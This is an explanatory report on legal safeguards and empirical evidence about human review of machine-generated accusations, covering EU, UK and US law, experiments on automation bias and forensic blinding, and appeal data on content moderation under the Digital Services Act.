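The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them, with a final deadline of December 2027 for systems such as those that assess benefit claims. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May 2026, a week after informal negotiations with Parliament, and offered to approve it if Parliament adopted the same text. The Commission's proposal postponed the chapter that contains the human oversight rules and the definition of a high-risk system. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on that definition, so people may not be able to use it until the postponed chapter applies.

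### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it with rules that now let most organisations make significant decisions by machine alone, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations that automate these decisions must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

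These safeguards apply only if there was no *meaningful human involvement* in the decision. The Act doesn't fully define the phrase, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and lets ministers specify what counts. According to Stevens & Bolton, the ICO's draft guidance adds tests of authority, understanding and power to override.

Joan's caseworker might pass all of these tests without having any independent evidence, because the tests cover only whether a human exercised judgment. The office would then owe Joan none of the Act's safeguards.

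Joan might do better in judicial review. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, suggest existing grounds for challenging an official who relied too heavily on a machine. The official may have ignored relevant considerations, followed the output with so little thought that they gave up their own discretion, or failed in the duty to find out the relevant facts. The last ground fits Joan's case best because nobody asked where she had been. Kazim and Tomlinson acknowledge that courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias. The argument would also be hard to prove without the office's records of how the caseworker decided.

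### Due process in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take someone's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to New York's welfare payments. Before New York stopped payments, a caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, a supervisor had to agree, and the recipient could ask a higher official to review the file and consider a written statement. The state offered a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

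The Court held that this was not enough. Before ending the payments, the state had to give adequate notice of its reasons and hold a hearing at which the recipient could speak, present evidence and question hostile witnesses. The decision-maker had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the original decision. They had to rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and explain the result. The Court was especially concerned that an eligible person would have nothing to live on while waiting.

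Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to require such a hearing before the government stopped disability benefits. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

George Eldridge lost because disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and because the Court thought written medical reports were fairly reliable. The Court gave little weight to the reversal rate on appeal, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions one counted.

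Courts don't put numbers on the three factors, but doing so shows how they interact. Suppose an American office is about to suspend a benefit of $600 a month. Let e be the share of such suspensions that are wrong and q the share of those mistakes that a safeguard would catch. Let H be the harm of a wrongful suspension, A the staff cost per case, and L the money that an ineligible person receives during the delay and never repays. If the safeguard clears no ineligible people, it is worthwhile when

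e × q × H > A + (1 − e) × L

Assume that 30% of the suspensions are wrong and that each wrongful one causes $2,000 of harm through missed rent and new debts:

| Safeguard before suspension | Mistakes caught | Staff cost | Harm avoided per case | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter naming the record, then a call after ten days | 60% | $30 | $360 | $170 |
| Full hearing after two months | 80% | $400 | $480 | $1,240 |

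The letter and call are clearly worthwhile, but the hearing costs another $1,070 and avoids only another $120 of harm. It would be worth adding to the call only if a wrongful suspension did more than about $18,000 of harm, as it might to a family that would lose its home. *Goldberg* still requires a hearing for welfare, so a state could not use this calculation to avoid holding one.

For a claimant with savings, the harm might be only $500, and even the call would cost more than it saved. The error rate matters just as much, because with $2,000 of harm, the call is worthwhile only if more than about 16% of suspensions are wrong. If an office has never checked a random sample of its decisions, neither the office nor the judge knows whether its error rate is that high.

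Under *Mathews*, courts also judge a procedure by how it works in most cases, not in rare ones. If phantom departures were very unusual, a court could uphold a procedure that was certain to fail Joan. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test treats accuracy as the only value of a hearing and leaves out the indignity of losing something important without being heard.

### Private accusers and private vendors

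Due process binds only the government. A social media company or bank that closes an American's account doesn't have to satisfy *Goldberg* or *Mathews*, and a student at a private university is protected mainly by the university's rules and contract law. The GDPR and the Digital Services Act protect people far better in this respect because they also bind private companies.

A public body that buys its system from a company must still provide due process, but the company may keep secret how the system works. Houston's school district used a private vendor's secret software to score its teachers, and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge reasoned that the vendor could keep its trade secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the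 scores to dismiss teachers.

Suing the vendor is harder because the accused person must usually show that the company was acting for the state. People accused by Michigan's unemployment fraud system tried to show this about its contractors.

### Can the law require reviewers to resist the machine?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to make effective human oversight possible. Reviewers must be able to interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of face recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

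Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a warning in the manual would not be enough to meet the provider's awareness duty. Automation bias has many causes, including tiredness, heavy workloads, complicated tasks and the way a screen presents information, and a warning removes none of them. Most of these causes arise in the office that uses the system, yet only the provider has an explicit duty concerning the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*, and conclude that both the provider and the company using the system should have to take measures that reduce the bias.

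Such a duty would be hard to enforce. One wrong decision doesn't prove that a reviewer was biased, because an unbiased reviewer would also make mistakes. A regulator would need many decisions and would have to know which were correct. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. An expert could, for example, check time stamps to see whether reviewers had spent long enough on each case.

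There is a reasonable case for the Act's weak wording. The law covers everything from hiring to asylum, and a measure that works in one setting may fail in another. Researchers are still unsure what causes the bias in each setting. Pushing reviewers to distrust the machine could also make them reject correct outputs. Standards bodies are drafting technical rules to fill in the details, and they can revise these rules more easily than Parliament can amend the Act.

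Laux and Ruschemeier accept this division of labour, but want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, which would require organisations to keep their measures up to date. The strictest version would require testing each review arrangement for automation bias. They expect standards bodies to be reluctant to require anything so expensive, and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists as a cheaper alternative. An office that rubber-stamps decisions might still pass such a checklist.

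Meeting the AI Act's oversight rules doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue from *SCHUFA* that an office's decisions could still be solely automated if the score decides the outcome in practice, even if the office trains its reviewers, warns them about automation bias and gives them full authority.

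## Experiments on whether reviewers correct or follow the machine

Researchers usually test reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch. People in these experiments often accept wrong answers, but they also reject correct ones. In one large trial, professionals used a machine's score well without simply following it.

### Checking an AI's answers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables and accepted or rejected one figure in each. Depending on the group, the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. The researchers scored everyone on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

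Workers handled about two thirds of those seven figures correctly, which is not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for counting emissions, even though the rules were on the screen. Similarly, a caseworker may notice a wrong date on a benefit file but miss that the rules allow what the claimant did.

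Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. When the machine accuses someone of misconduct, these two kinds of mistake affect different people. If dismissing a flag takes more work than upholding it, more innocent people stay accused, and a manager who looks only at overall accuracy won't notice.

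Workers treated the later figures about the same whether the first three were right or wrong. An early error can only make people more careful if they notice it. Workers' attitudes mattered more. Those who had said in a survey a week earlier that they were wary of AI and automation were more accurate, because they accepted fewer wrong figures. But suspicion helps when four in seven answers are wrong. If a machine were right 95% of the time, the same suspicion would mostly lead people to reject correct answers. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the workers had taken the survey.

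Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova studied reviewers who could adjust the machine's answer. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, their summary on Oxford Law Blogs, describes 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, who predicted other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose human estimates that nearly matched the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate.

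When students had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% chose the model. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did, they tended to change it by less. An office with reviewers like these could truthfully report that its staff can change any decision and feel confident doing so, even though their review made its decisions worse.

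The students adjusted the model's advice less often than nearly identical human advice, which fits automation bias. But they handled large errors badly whether the advice came from the model or a human, so distrusting computers wouldn't have been enough to fix the problem. They had little besides a short profile to help them tell good advice from bad.

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. A fraud reviewer who made this mistake would dismiss many correct flags.

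Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This makes sense if a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine mostly adds mistakes.

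### Professionals who know something the machine doesn't

The best result for human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases and about 170 social workers in one American county. Teams of about five workers meet each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. In a random share of cases, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Workers were free to ignore the score, and they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions when it was available.

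Children in the cases with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The overall share of families investigated stayed the same, so the teams must have chosen better which families to investigate. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so the improvement didn't come from following the machine. Notes from the meetings suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, the teams could pay more attention to what had changed at home. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure.

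Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to infer this from the data because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

Unlike the Zurich students, these workers had the caller's new allegation, which the algorithm did not use, and they knew what went into the score. The score also wasn't an accusation for the team to confirm, since a person had already reported the family. The trial is therefore good evidence that professionals can use a score without automatically following it, but weaker evidence about how they would treat a flag. Its main outcome was harm to children, so it also doesn't show how many families the teams investigated without good reason.

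### Face matches and stereotypes

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) set a task much closer to an accusation. Their 149 online participants compared a picture of an armed robber with three faces that face recognition software had supposedly returned as possible matches. The researchers had found all three faces by searching online for lookalikes, so the right answer was almost certainly "none of them".

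Only 37 participants gave that answer, while 110 identified one of the lookalikes as the robber. The researchers had randomly assigned the three faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the top score as most similar to the robber, at 4.21 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the other two. But the score had no detectable effect on whom they accused. Of those who picked someone, 34.5% chose the face with the highest score and 33.6% chose the one with the lowest.

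Even the effect on similarity is uncertain, because the face with the highest score always came first, and people may simply favour the first face they see. A more serious problem is that three in four participants accused someone at all, which hiding the scores would not have prevented. It isn't clear how much the software contributed to these accusations, because no group saw the same faces without being told that software had picked them.

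In a second task, one randomly chosen lookalike came with a note that he had been convicted of similar crimes and recently paroled. Participants picked that man most often. Irrelevant information about a suspect can therefore change an identification even when the machine's score stays the same.

A machine's ranking seems to influence even professionals. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier experiment in which researchers shuffled the lists of possible fingerprint matches that police computers produce, then gave them to fingerprint examiners. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

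Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested in the Netherlands for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They gave people predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. In their first experiment, 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the second, 904 participants followed a prediction of poor performance more often if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

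Their third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over false fraud accusations against parents who claimed childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade. But civil servants may also differ from the general public, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

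Later research is also mixed. Glickman and Sharot (2024), cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people who interact with a biased AI can become more biased themselves. In the child protection trial, by contrast, the score seems to have reduced a disparity. Teams without it investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors, while teams with it investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills treat this result cautiously because only 4% of the children in the trial were Black. A low score may give officials a reason to drop a suspicion they would otherwise have acted on, while a high score that matches a stereotype may give them another reason to believe it.

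### Hiding the first examiner's conclusion

In many forensic laboratories, a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. This lets researchers test *blinding*, which means not telling the second examiner what the first concluded.

*Cognitive Biases in the Peer Review of Bullet and Cartridge Case Comparison* reports on real firearms cases. Examiners disagreed about 42.3% of the proposed conclusions when the second examiner worked blind, and about 12.5% when the second examiner knew the first examiner's conclusion. The odds of having their conclusion reported as the final one were about 2.5 times as high for higher-status examiners as for lower-status examiners. Scientific American reports that in 2023 a prominent firearms examiner testified to never having seen a second examiner disagree with the first in more than 50 years of practice.

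The gap of 30 percentage points is large, but not all of it represents mistakes that blinding would have caught. The examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence, which can be a matter of degree, and nobody knew the true answers in these cases. Some disagreement also comes from examiners' own inconsistency. The slides *Langenburg Bias and Statistics* describe a test in which six fingerprint experts each looked again at eight cases. They gave inconsistent answers in six of the 48 re-examinations, and in two of those six nobody had told them anything that might sway them.

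Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 fingerprint experts the same six comparisons, for which the correct answers were known. Fifteen experts saw only the prints. Twelve also saw conclusions that they believed came from a trained examiner, and sixteen saw conclusions supposedly from an internationally known expert in a real case. The experts who saw a conclusion were more reluctant to declare a match, whereas simple deference would have led them to declare more matches. The experts made four errors. Novices, who were medical students with no training in fingerprints, made 46, though there were more of them, and the extra information swayed them more.

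Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, tested 109 American fingerprint examiners with prints whose true source was known. In the final round, some examiners checked a match that one earlier examiner had declared. Others checked a match that they believed a second examiner had already confirmed:

| What the examiner saw | Correct matches upheld | False matches upheld |
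|---|---|---|
| One earlier conclusion | 487 of 517 (94%) | 0 of 15 |
| Two earlier conclusions | 178 of 244 (73%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |

The study tests whether a second endorsement makes examiners more likely to agree with a match. It doesn't measure the effect of blinding, since both groups knew that someone had declared a match. For correct matches, the second endorsement did not increase agreement. Examiners who saw two conclusions answered "inconclusive" to 21% of the correct matches, compared with 3% in the other group, though the two groups had different prints, which may explain part of the difference. For false matches, the sample is too small to show a difference, because 0 of 15 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

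These examiners were much better at rejecting false matches than most of the reviewers in the other experiments, but their task may have been easier. In 35 of the 42 false matches made earlier in the study, the examiner appeared to have made a clerical error, such as writing down the left index finger instead of the right, which a second examiner should catch. Examiners who unknowingly rechecked their own false matches repeated five of 16. This suggests that review by a different examiner adds more than a recheck by the same one, though the numbers are small.

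*Can knowledge of another person's decision bias fingerprint examinations?* reports another experiment, in which researchers planted an earlier participant's false "match" in the room. It made no significant difference to the final decisions.

The results may conflict because examiners who know they are being tested expect traps. They also lose nothing by disagreeing with a stranger's worksheet, whereas in casework they may have to contradict a senior colleague. If so, the firearms figures are a better guide to casework. They support blinding as a way to bring out disagreements, but someone still has to find out which examiner is right.

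### Which remedies have measurable effects?

Researchers have mostly tested remedies on different tasks and measured different outcomes, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared directly. Blinding produced the largest change of any remedy described here, but that change was in how often people disagreed rather than how often they were right.

Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer is a weaker form of blinding. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people who made decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first and could then change their answer, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some had to ask for it. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the arrangement less. The main result pools the three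 designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of judging first.

Explanations alone have not reliably improved people's performance. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between experiments that included AI explanations and those that didn't. Beck and colleagues cite a study by Spitzer and colleagues (2024) in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. A reviewer who reads a fluent account of why Joan has probably moved to Spain may feel better informed without having learned anything that could prove the account wrong.

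Warnings work better when given as training. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) had people monitor a simulated flight, alone or in pairs, with a computer that sometimes gave wrong instructions and sometimes failed to report a problem. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the computer had missed. The first effect is the one that matters to someone accused by a machine, because a reviewer who upholds a false flag is following a wrong instruction. Pairs did no better than people working alone, which is discouraging for offices that rely on two people signing off.

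*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by the same group, tested the effect of accountability in another flight simulation. Participants made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is encouraging for offices that hold staff accountable for wrong accusations as well as missed frauds.

Beck and colleagues cite Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who found that people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. But giving people more time may not help as much as this finding implies. In the emissions experiment, the time workers spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy before adjusting for other characteristics. After adjustment, slower workers let fewer errors through but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers had not assigned anyone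 to work slowly, so the slower workers may have differed in other ways.

Paying for accuracy had no meaningful effect in the same experiment. Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was worth about 7.5p to the average worker, so the result is weak evidence about larger incentives. Earlier studies found mixed results on whether paying online workers for performance helps. Paying reviewers for each error they catch would be a different policy, and could tempt them to dismiss correct flags.

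The typing requirement suggests a simpler change: making agreement and disagreement take equal effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a written reason in both cases. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the machine's answers and another correct the answers the first group rejects. Their experiment measured the harm from unequal effort but didn't test either remedy.

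Forensic researchers have tried fingerprint line-ups, in which the examiner sees the suspect's print alongside others known not to match, so an examiner who expects a match can't simply pick the only print available. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* found that line-ups reduced false matches even when used only to check an earlier decision, but the participants were novices. For computer-generated lists, *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police force that is considering removing the score and shuffling the candidates, and calls for more research on how this would affect examiners' results. The face recognition experiment is a reason for caution, because most participants chose an innocent person whatever the score.

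### Paid staff under quotas

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies trials by whether they took place in real use or a contrived setting, and by how many decisions each person made. Most of the experiments on reviewers used contrived settings and had each person make few decisions. The emissions workers checked ten tables each, at 48 seconds per table after the first three. At that pace, a full-time reviewer would check more than 500 in a seven-hour day. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short for tiredness to show, and that typing corrections might feel more burdensome over hours of work.

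Errors are also far more common in some experiments than in many offices. Someone who knows that the machine is often wrong has much more reason to keep looking than a reviewer who has upheld 200 correct flags in a row. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on an algorithm more after it has performed well. This could make staff worse than experimental participants at catching errors, but staff also have training and may remember an earlier case in which the same kind of record was wrong.

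Most participants also don't answer to a manager. The emissions workers received the same basic pay whether they accepted or rejected a figure, and nobody asked them why they rejected more than the team's average. A quota would combine time pressure with unequal effort between accepting and rejecting, each of which made people accept more wrong answers when researchers tested it separately. Together they would probably make people accept even more, but these experiments don't estimate how many more.

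Using a machine for a long time may change how people work without it. Beck and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that people were less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone after using AI. If an experiment alternates between cases with and without the machine, a similar effect could lower performance on the unaided cases and make the machine look more helpful than it is.

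People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Undark (2026) reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center avoided this by mixing mock samples into routine casework, so analysts did not know which cases were real. A benefit office could use mock cases in the same way to see how its staff perform under their actual quotas.

None of the experiments with planted errors let reviewers ask the accused a question, so they can't show how often staff would look for evidence missing from a file like Joan's.

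## Records from content moderation appeals

Social media companies handle more appeals than any experiment could, and people who lose those appeals lose real posts and accounts. In the experiments, researchers planted the errors, so they knew which decisions were wrong. The companies' records show how often a second reviewer disagreed with the first decision, but not which of the two was right.

### Appeals to the platform itself

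A user in the EU can complain to the platform that removed their post or suspended their account. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have challenged 165 million decisions through such complaints since the Act began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Like any reversal rate, the 30% does not measure how often platforms' decisions are wrong.

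The Commission's announcement gives one total for all platforms. It doesn't separate Facebook from TikTok, automated first decisions from human ones, or removed posts from suspended accounts, and reversal rates could differ widely between these groups. If 15 million of the appeals were about accounts, the overall reversal rate would be 30% whether platforms reversed no suspensions and 33% of the appealed decisions about posts, or every appealed suspension and 23% of the decisions about posts.

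Reversal rates reported separately for machine and human decisions would still be hard to compare. If a platform automates the easy cases, such as copies of known spam, and leaves the doubtful ones to people, the machine's decisions could be reversed less often even if the machine is worse at judging any given post.

The Commission also reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, not to remove content that someone had reported as illegal. A reviewer who reverses a decision has therefore usually found that the platform misapplied its own rule, without deciding whether the rule was fair.

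Although the Act forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone, it is unclear how many of these appeals reach a human. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that AI systems would make moderation decisions, with people playing a central role in the most critical ones, such as appeals against deactivated accounts. Meta didn't answer when the German news site netzpolitik.org asked whether it guarantees human oversight of every appeal, and how an appeal can work if the system that imposed the ban also judges the appeal. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only to AI. Such an appeal would correct few errors if the second system makes the same mistakes as the first.

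Two cases Ströbele Romero describes show how an appeal can fail before anyone considers the evidence. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, lost two Instagram accounts in May 2026 because Meta had disabled the Facebook account linked to them. Meta's email gave no specific reason. When he followed the link to appeal, Meta told him it was reviewing his documents, though he had not sent any. Ann Austin, who runs the arts platform PRAZZLE Arts from Hamburg, paid for a subscription that promises access to human support. She reached one person, who couldn't help, and Meta permanently deactivated the account a few months later. Meta told netzpolitik.org that it gives the reasons the Act requires. Press reports like these can't show how common such failures are, because people whose appeals worked have little reason to contact a journalist.

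### Removed posts and posts left up

Users who don't trust the platform can turn to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the largest. It asks the platform for the disputed content, compares it with the platform's rules and issues a non-binding decision. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favor.

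Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* counts 2,907 decisions that reviewers made after seeing the content. In 1,714 of them, or 59%, the reviewers overturned the platform's decision. The Appeals Centre made another 7,378 decisions by default. Across both kinds, users won 88% of the time, but in most of those wins no reviewer had seen the content.

The 59% also mixes two kinds of dispute. Some users complain that the platform wrongly punished them. Others have reported somebody else's post as hateful or fraudulent, and complain that the platform left it up. The second group are accusers, so a win for them means that the platform missed a violation. The numbers of default decisions in this table are approximate, and the one for suspended accounts is what remains after subtracting the other two:

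| Dispute | Appellant is the accused | Decided on the content | Platform overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed post | Yes | Nearly 600 | 52% | 1,200 |
| Suspended account | Yes | Fewer than 150 | 35% | 5,000 |
| Reported post left up | No | More than 2,100 | 63% | 1,100 |

About three quarters of the content decisions were therefore about posts left up. Among users challenging an accusation against themselves, a little under half won once a reviewer had seen the content. That rate is still high, and it is much more useful to an accused person than 59% or 88%.

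The Appeals Centre overturned 55% of Facebook's decisions to remove posts, 49% of TikTok's and 47% of Instagram's. These differences could easily be chance, since there were 341 cases for Facebook and only 83 for TikTok. The type of rule seems to matter more. Users won 65% of 100 disputes over restricted goods and services, but 48% of 229 disputes over nudity and sexual activity. In one nudity dispute, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

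The contrast was largest for hate speech. Users whose own posts had been removed as hate speech won 45% of the time, while users who had reported hate speech that stayed up won 70%. Different people bring the two kinds of dispute, so the gap does not show that platforms are too lenient. Three civil society organisations submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes over posts left up, and organisations that monitor hate speech professionally can pick clear violations. Someone whose own post has just been removed is less able to judge it impartially.

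The Appeals Centre's earlier figures also include default decisions, made without reviewers seeing the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers November 2024 to August 2025, lists more than 1,500 decisions, over three quarters of them against the platform. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that about two thirds of those reversals were default decisions. Assuming reviewers saw the content in every case the platform won, they overturned only about half of the decisions they could examine.

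The latest report, from November 2026, covers October 2025 to September 2026, and six of those months also appear in the previous report. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), people submitted 43,000 disputes, and reviewers overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where they saw the content. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) adds that more than 19,600 of the disputes were initially eligible and that reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000.

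The jump from 59% to 74% doesn't show that platforms now make more false accusations. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* describes more than 1,000 disputes over suspected scams that platforms had left up, and in 86% of them the content did break the rules. Those cases account for only part of the increase, since the rate would still be around 71% without them. The rest could come from removed posts, other posts left up or a change in which cases platforms choose to supply, and the overall percentage isn't enough to tell these apart.

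### Suspended accounts

Losing an account usually does more harm than losing a post, but the evidence about suspensions is much weaker. The Appeals Centre began taking disputes about suspensions in mid-2025, and they soon became its largest category. By March 2026 it had received over 5,000 eligible suspension disputes and decided fewer than 150 based on the content. More than 4,600 eligible disputes were about Facebook and Instagram suspensions, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them.

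The 35% reversal rate therefore describes about 3% of the decided suspension disputes, and platforms control which ones. If platforms are more likely to send evidence when the violation is obvious, mistakes are more common among the unreviewed suspensions than among the reviewed ones. Mistakes are less common there if platforms often don't bother to send evidence even when they know they are right. Reviewers found about 50 suspensions wrong and 100 right, and about 5,000 cases remain unknown, so the true share of wrong suspensions among these disputes could be anywhere from 1% to 98%.

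The Appeals Centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send only the short biography from the user's profile, which is of little use. In some cases they argue that the dispute procedure doesn't cover repeated sharing of violating content. The Appeals Centre rejects this argument.

The request may also be unsuitable for many suspensions. Most of the eligible cases were about the platforms' account policies, not a particular kind of post. A platform may have suspended an account because of a pattern of logins, a link to another banned account or several earlier violations, and a single post would then prove little either way. A reviewer would need the whole record, including the signal that triggered the flag. Platforms may be reluctant to reveal those signals, as governments are with fraud indicators.

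Two disputes with TikTok show how the Appeals Centre rules when it receives the evidence. It upheld the suspension of a user in the Netherlands who had praised throwing a brick into someone's home. In a Romanian case, TikTok had suspended a user for hate speech, but the Appeals Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and delete the *strike*, the mark against the account that can count toward later punishments. TikTok told the Appeals Centre that it had done so. If the strike had stayed, the same mistake could have contributed to the user losing the account later, despite the successful appeal.

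Some people can't get even a default decision. In the year to March 2026, the Appeals Centre did not accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation or child sexual abuse material. Irish Legal News says that in the Centre's next report, child exploitation and abuse made up 29% of eligible disputes from Ireland, so at least some of the most serious accusations now reach it. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the Hungarian dispute body rejected complaints from people whose accounts the platform had suspended after a hack. The body found no distinct decision to challenge, though the users had lost their accounts because of someone else's actions.

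### Why a default win often restores nothing

A default decision puts the burden of proof on the platform, whereas Joan's benefit office put it on her. The rule is sensible because a user whose account has disappeared often can't produce its posts.

The rule does not show which users are innocent. A platform's failure to send the content would be evidence for the user only if it happened more often with wrong suspensions than with justified ones. In these disputes, platforms failed to send it about 97% of the time. Even if 35% of the suspensions were wrong and platforms had failed to send the content in every one of those cases, they would still have failed in about 95% of the justified ones. Because the failure is almost equally likely either way, it should barely change anyone's view of whether the suspension was justified.

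The main purpose of such a rule is to make the platform produce its evidence, and it fails at this if losing costs nothing. Let v be the value to the platform of keeping a suspension, k the cost of finding and sending the evidence, r the chance of losing once a reviewer sees it, and i the chance that the platform carries out a ruling against it. If the platform stays silent, it loses by default, at an expected cost of i × v. If it sends the evidence, the expected cost is k + r × i × v. It will therefore send the evidence only if

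k < (1 − r) × i × v

Suppose that keeping a suspension is worth €20 to the platform and that the platform loses 35% of reviewed cases. It should be willing to spend up to €13 on finding the evidence if it carries out every adverse ruling, but no more than €1.30 if it carries out one in ten. By this calculation, a platform that ignores default rulings has no reason to search for evidence, although a regulator might still punish it for breaching the Act's requirement to engage in good faith.

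The user wins the appeal but doesn't get the account back. The Appeals Centre says it hears from frustrated users in this position every week. The platform also can't learn from a default ruling, because no reviewer has identified a mistake. Making these rulings binding would restore innocent users' accounts, but if the 35% rate applied to all the unreviewed suspensions, about 3,250 of the 5,000 restored accounts would be ones the platform had been right to suspend. Platforms might then send the evidence to avoid having to restore such accounts.

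### The privacy objection

In the period covered by the first report, the Appeals Centre received no evidence from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. According to Black Belt News Network, a YouTube spokesperson said the reason was that the Appeals Centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing user data, and added that YouTube has its own appeals system.

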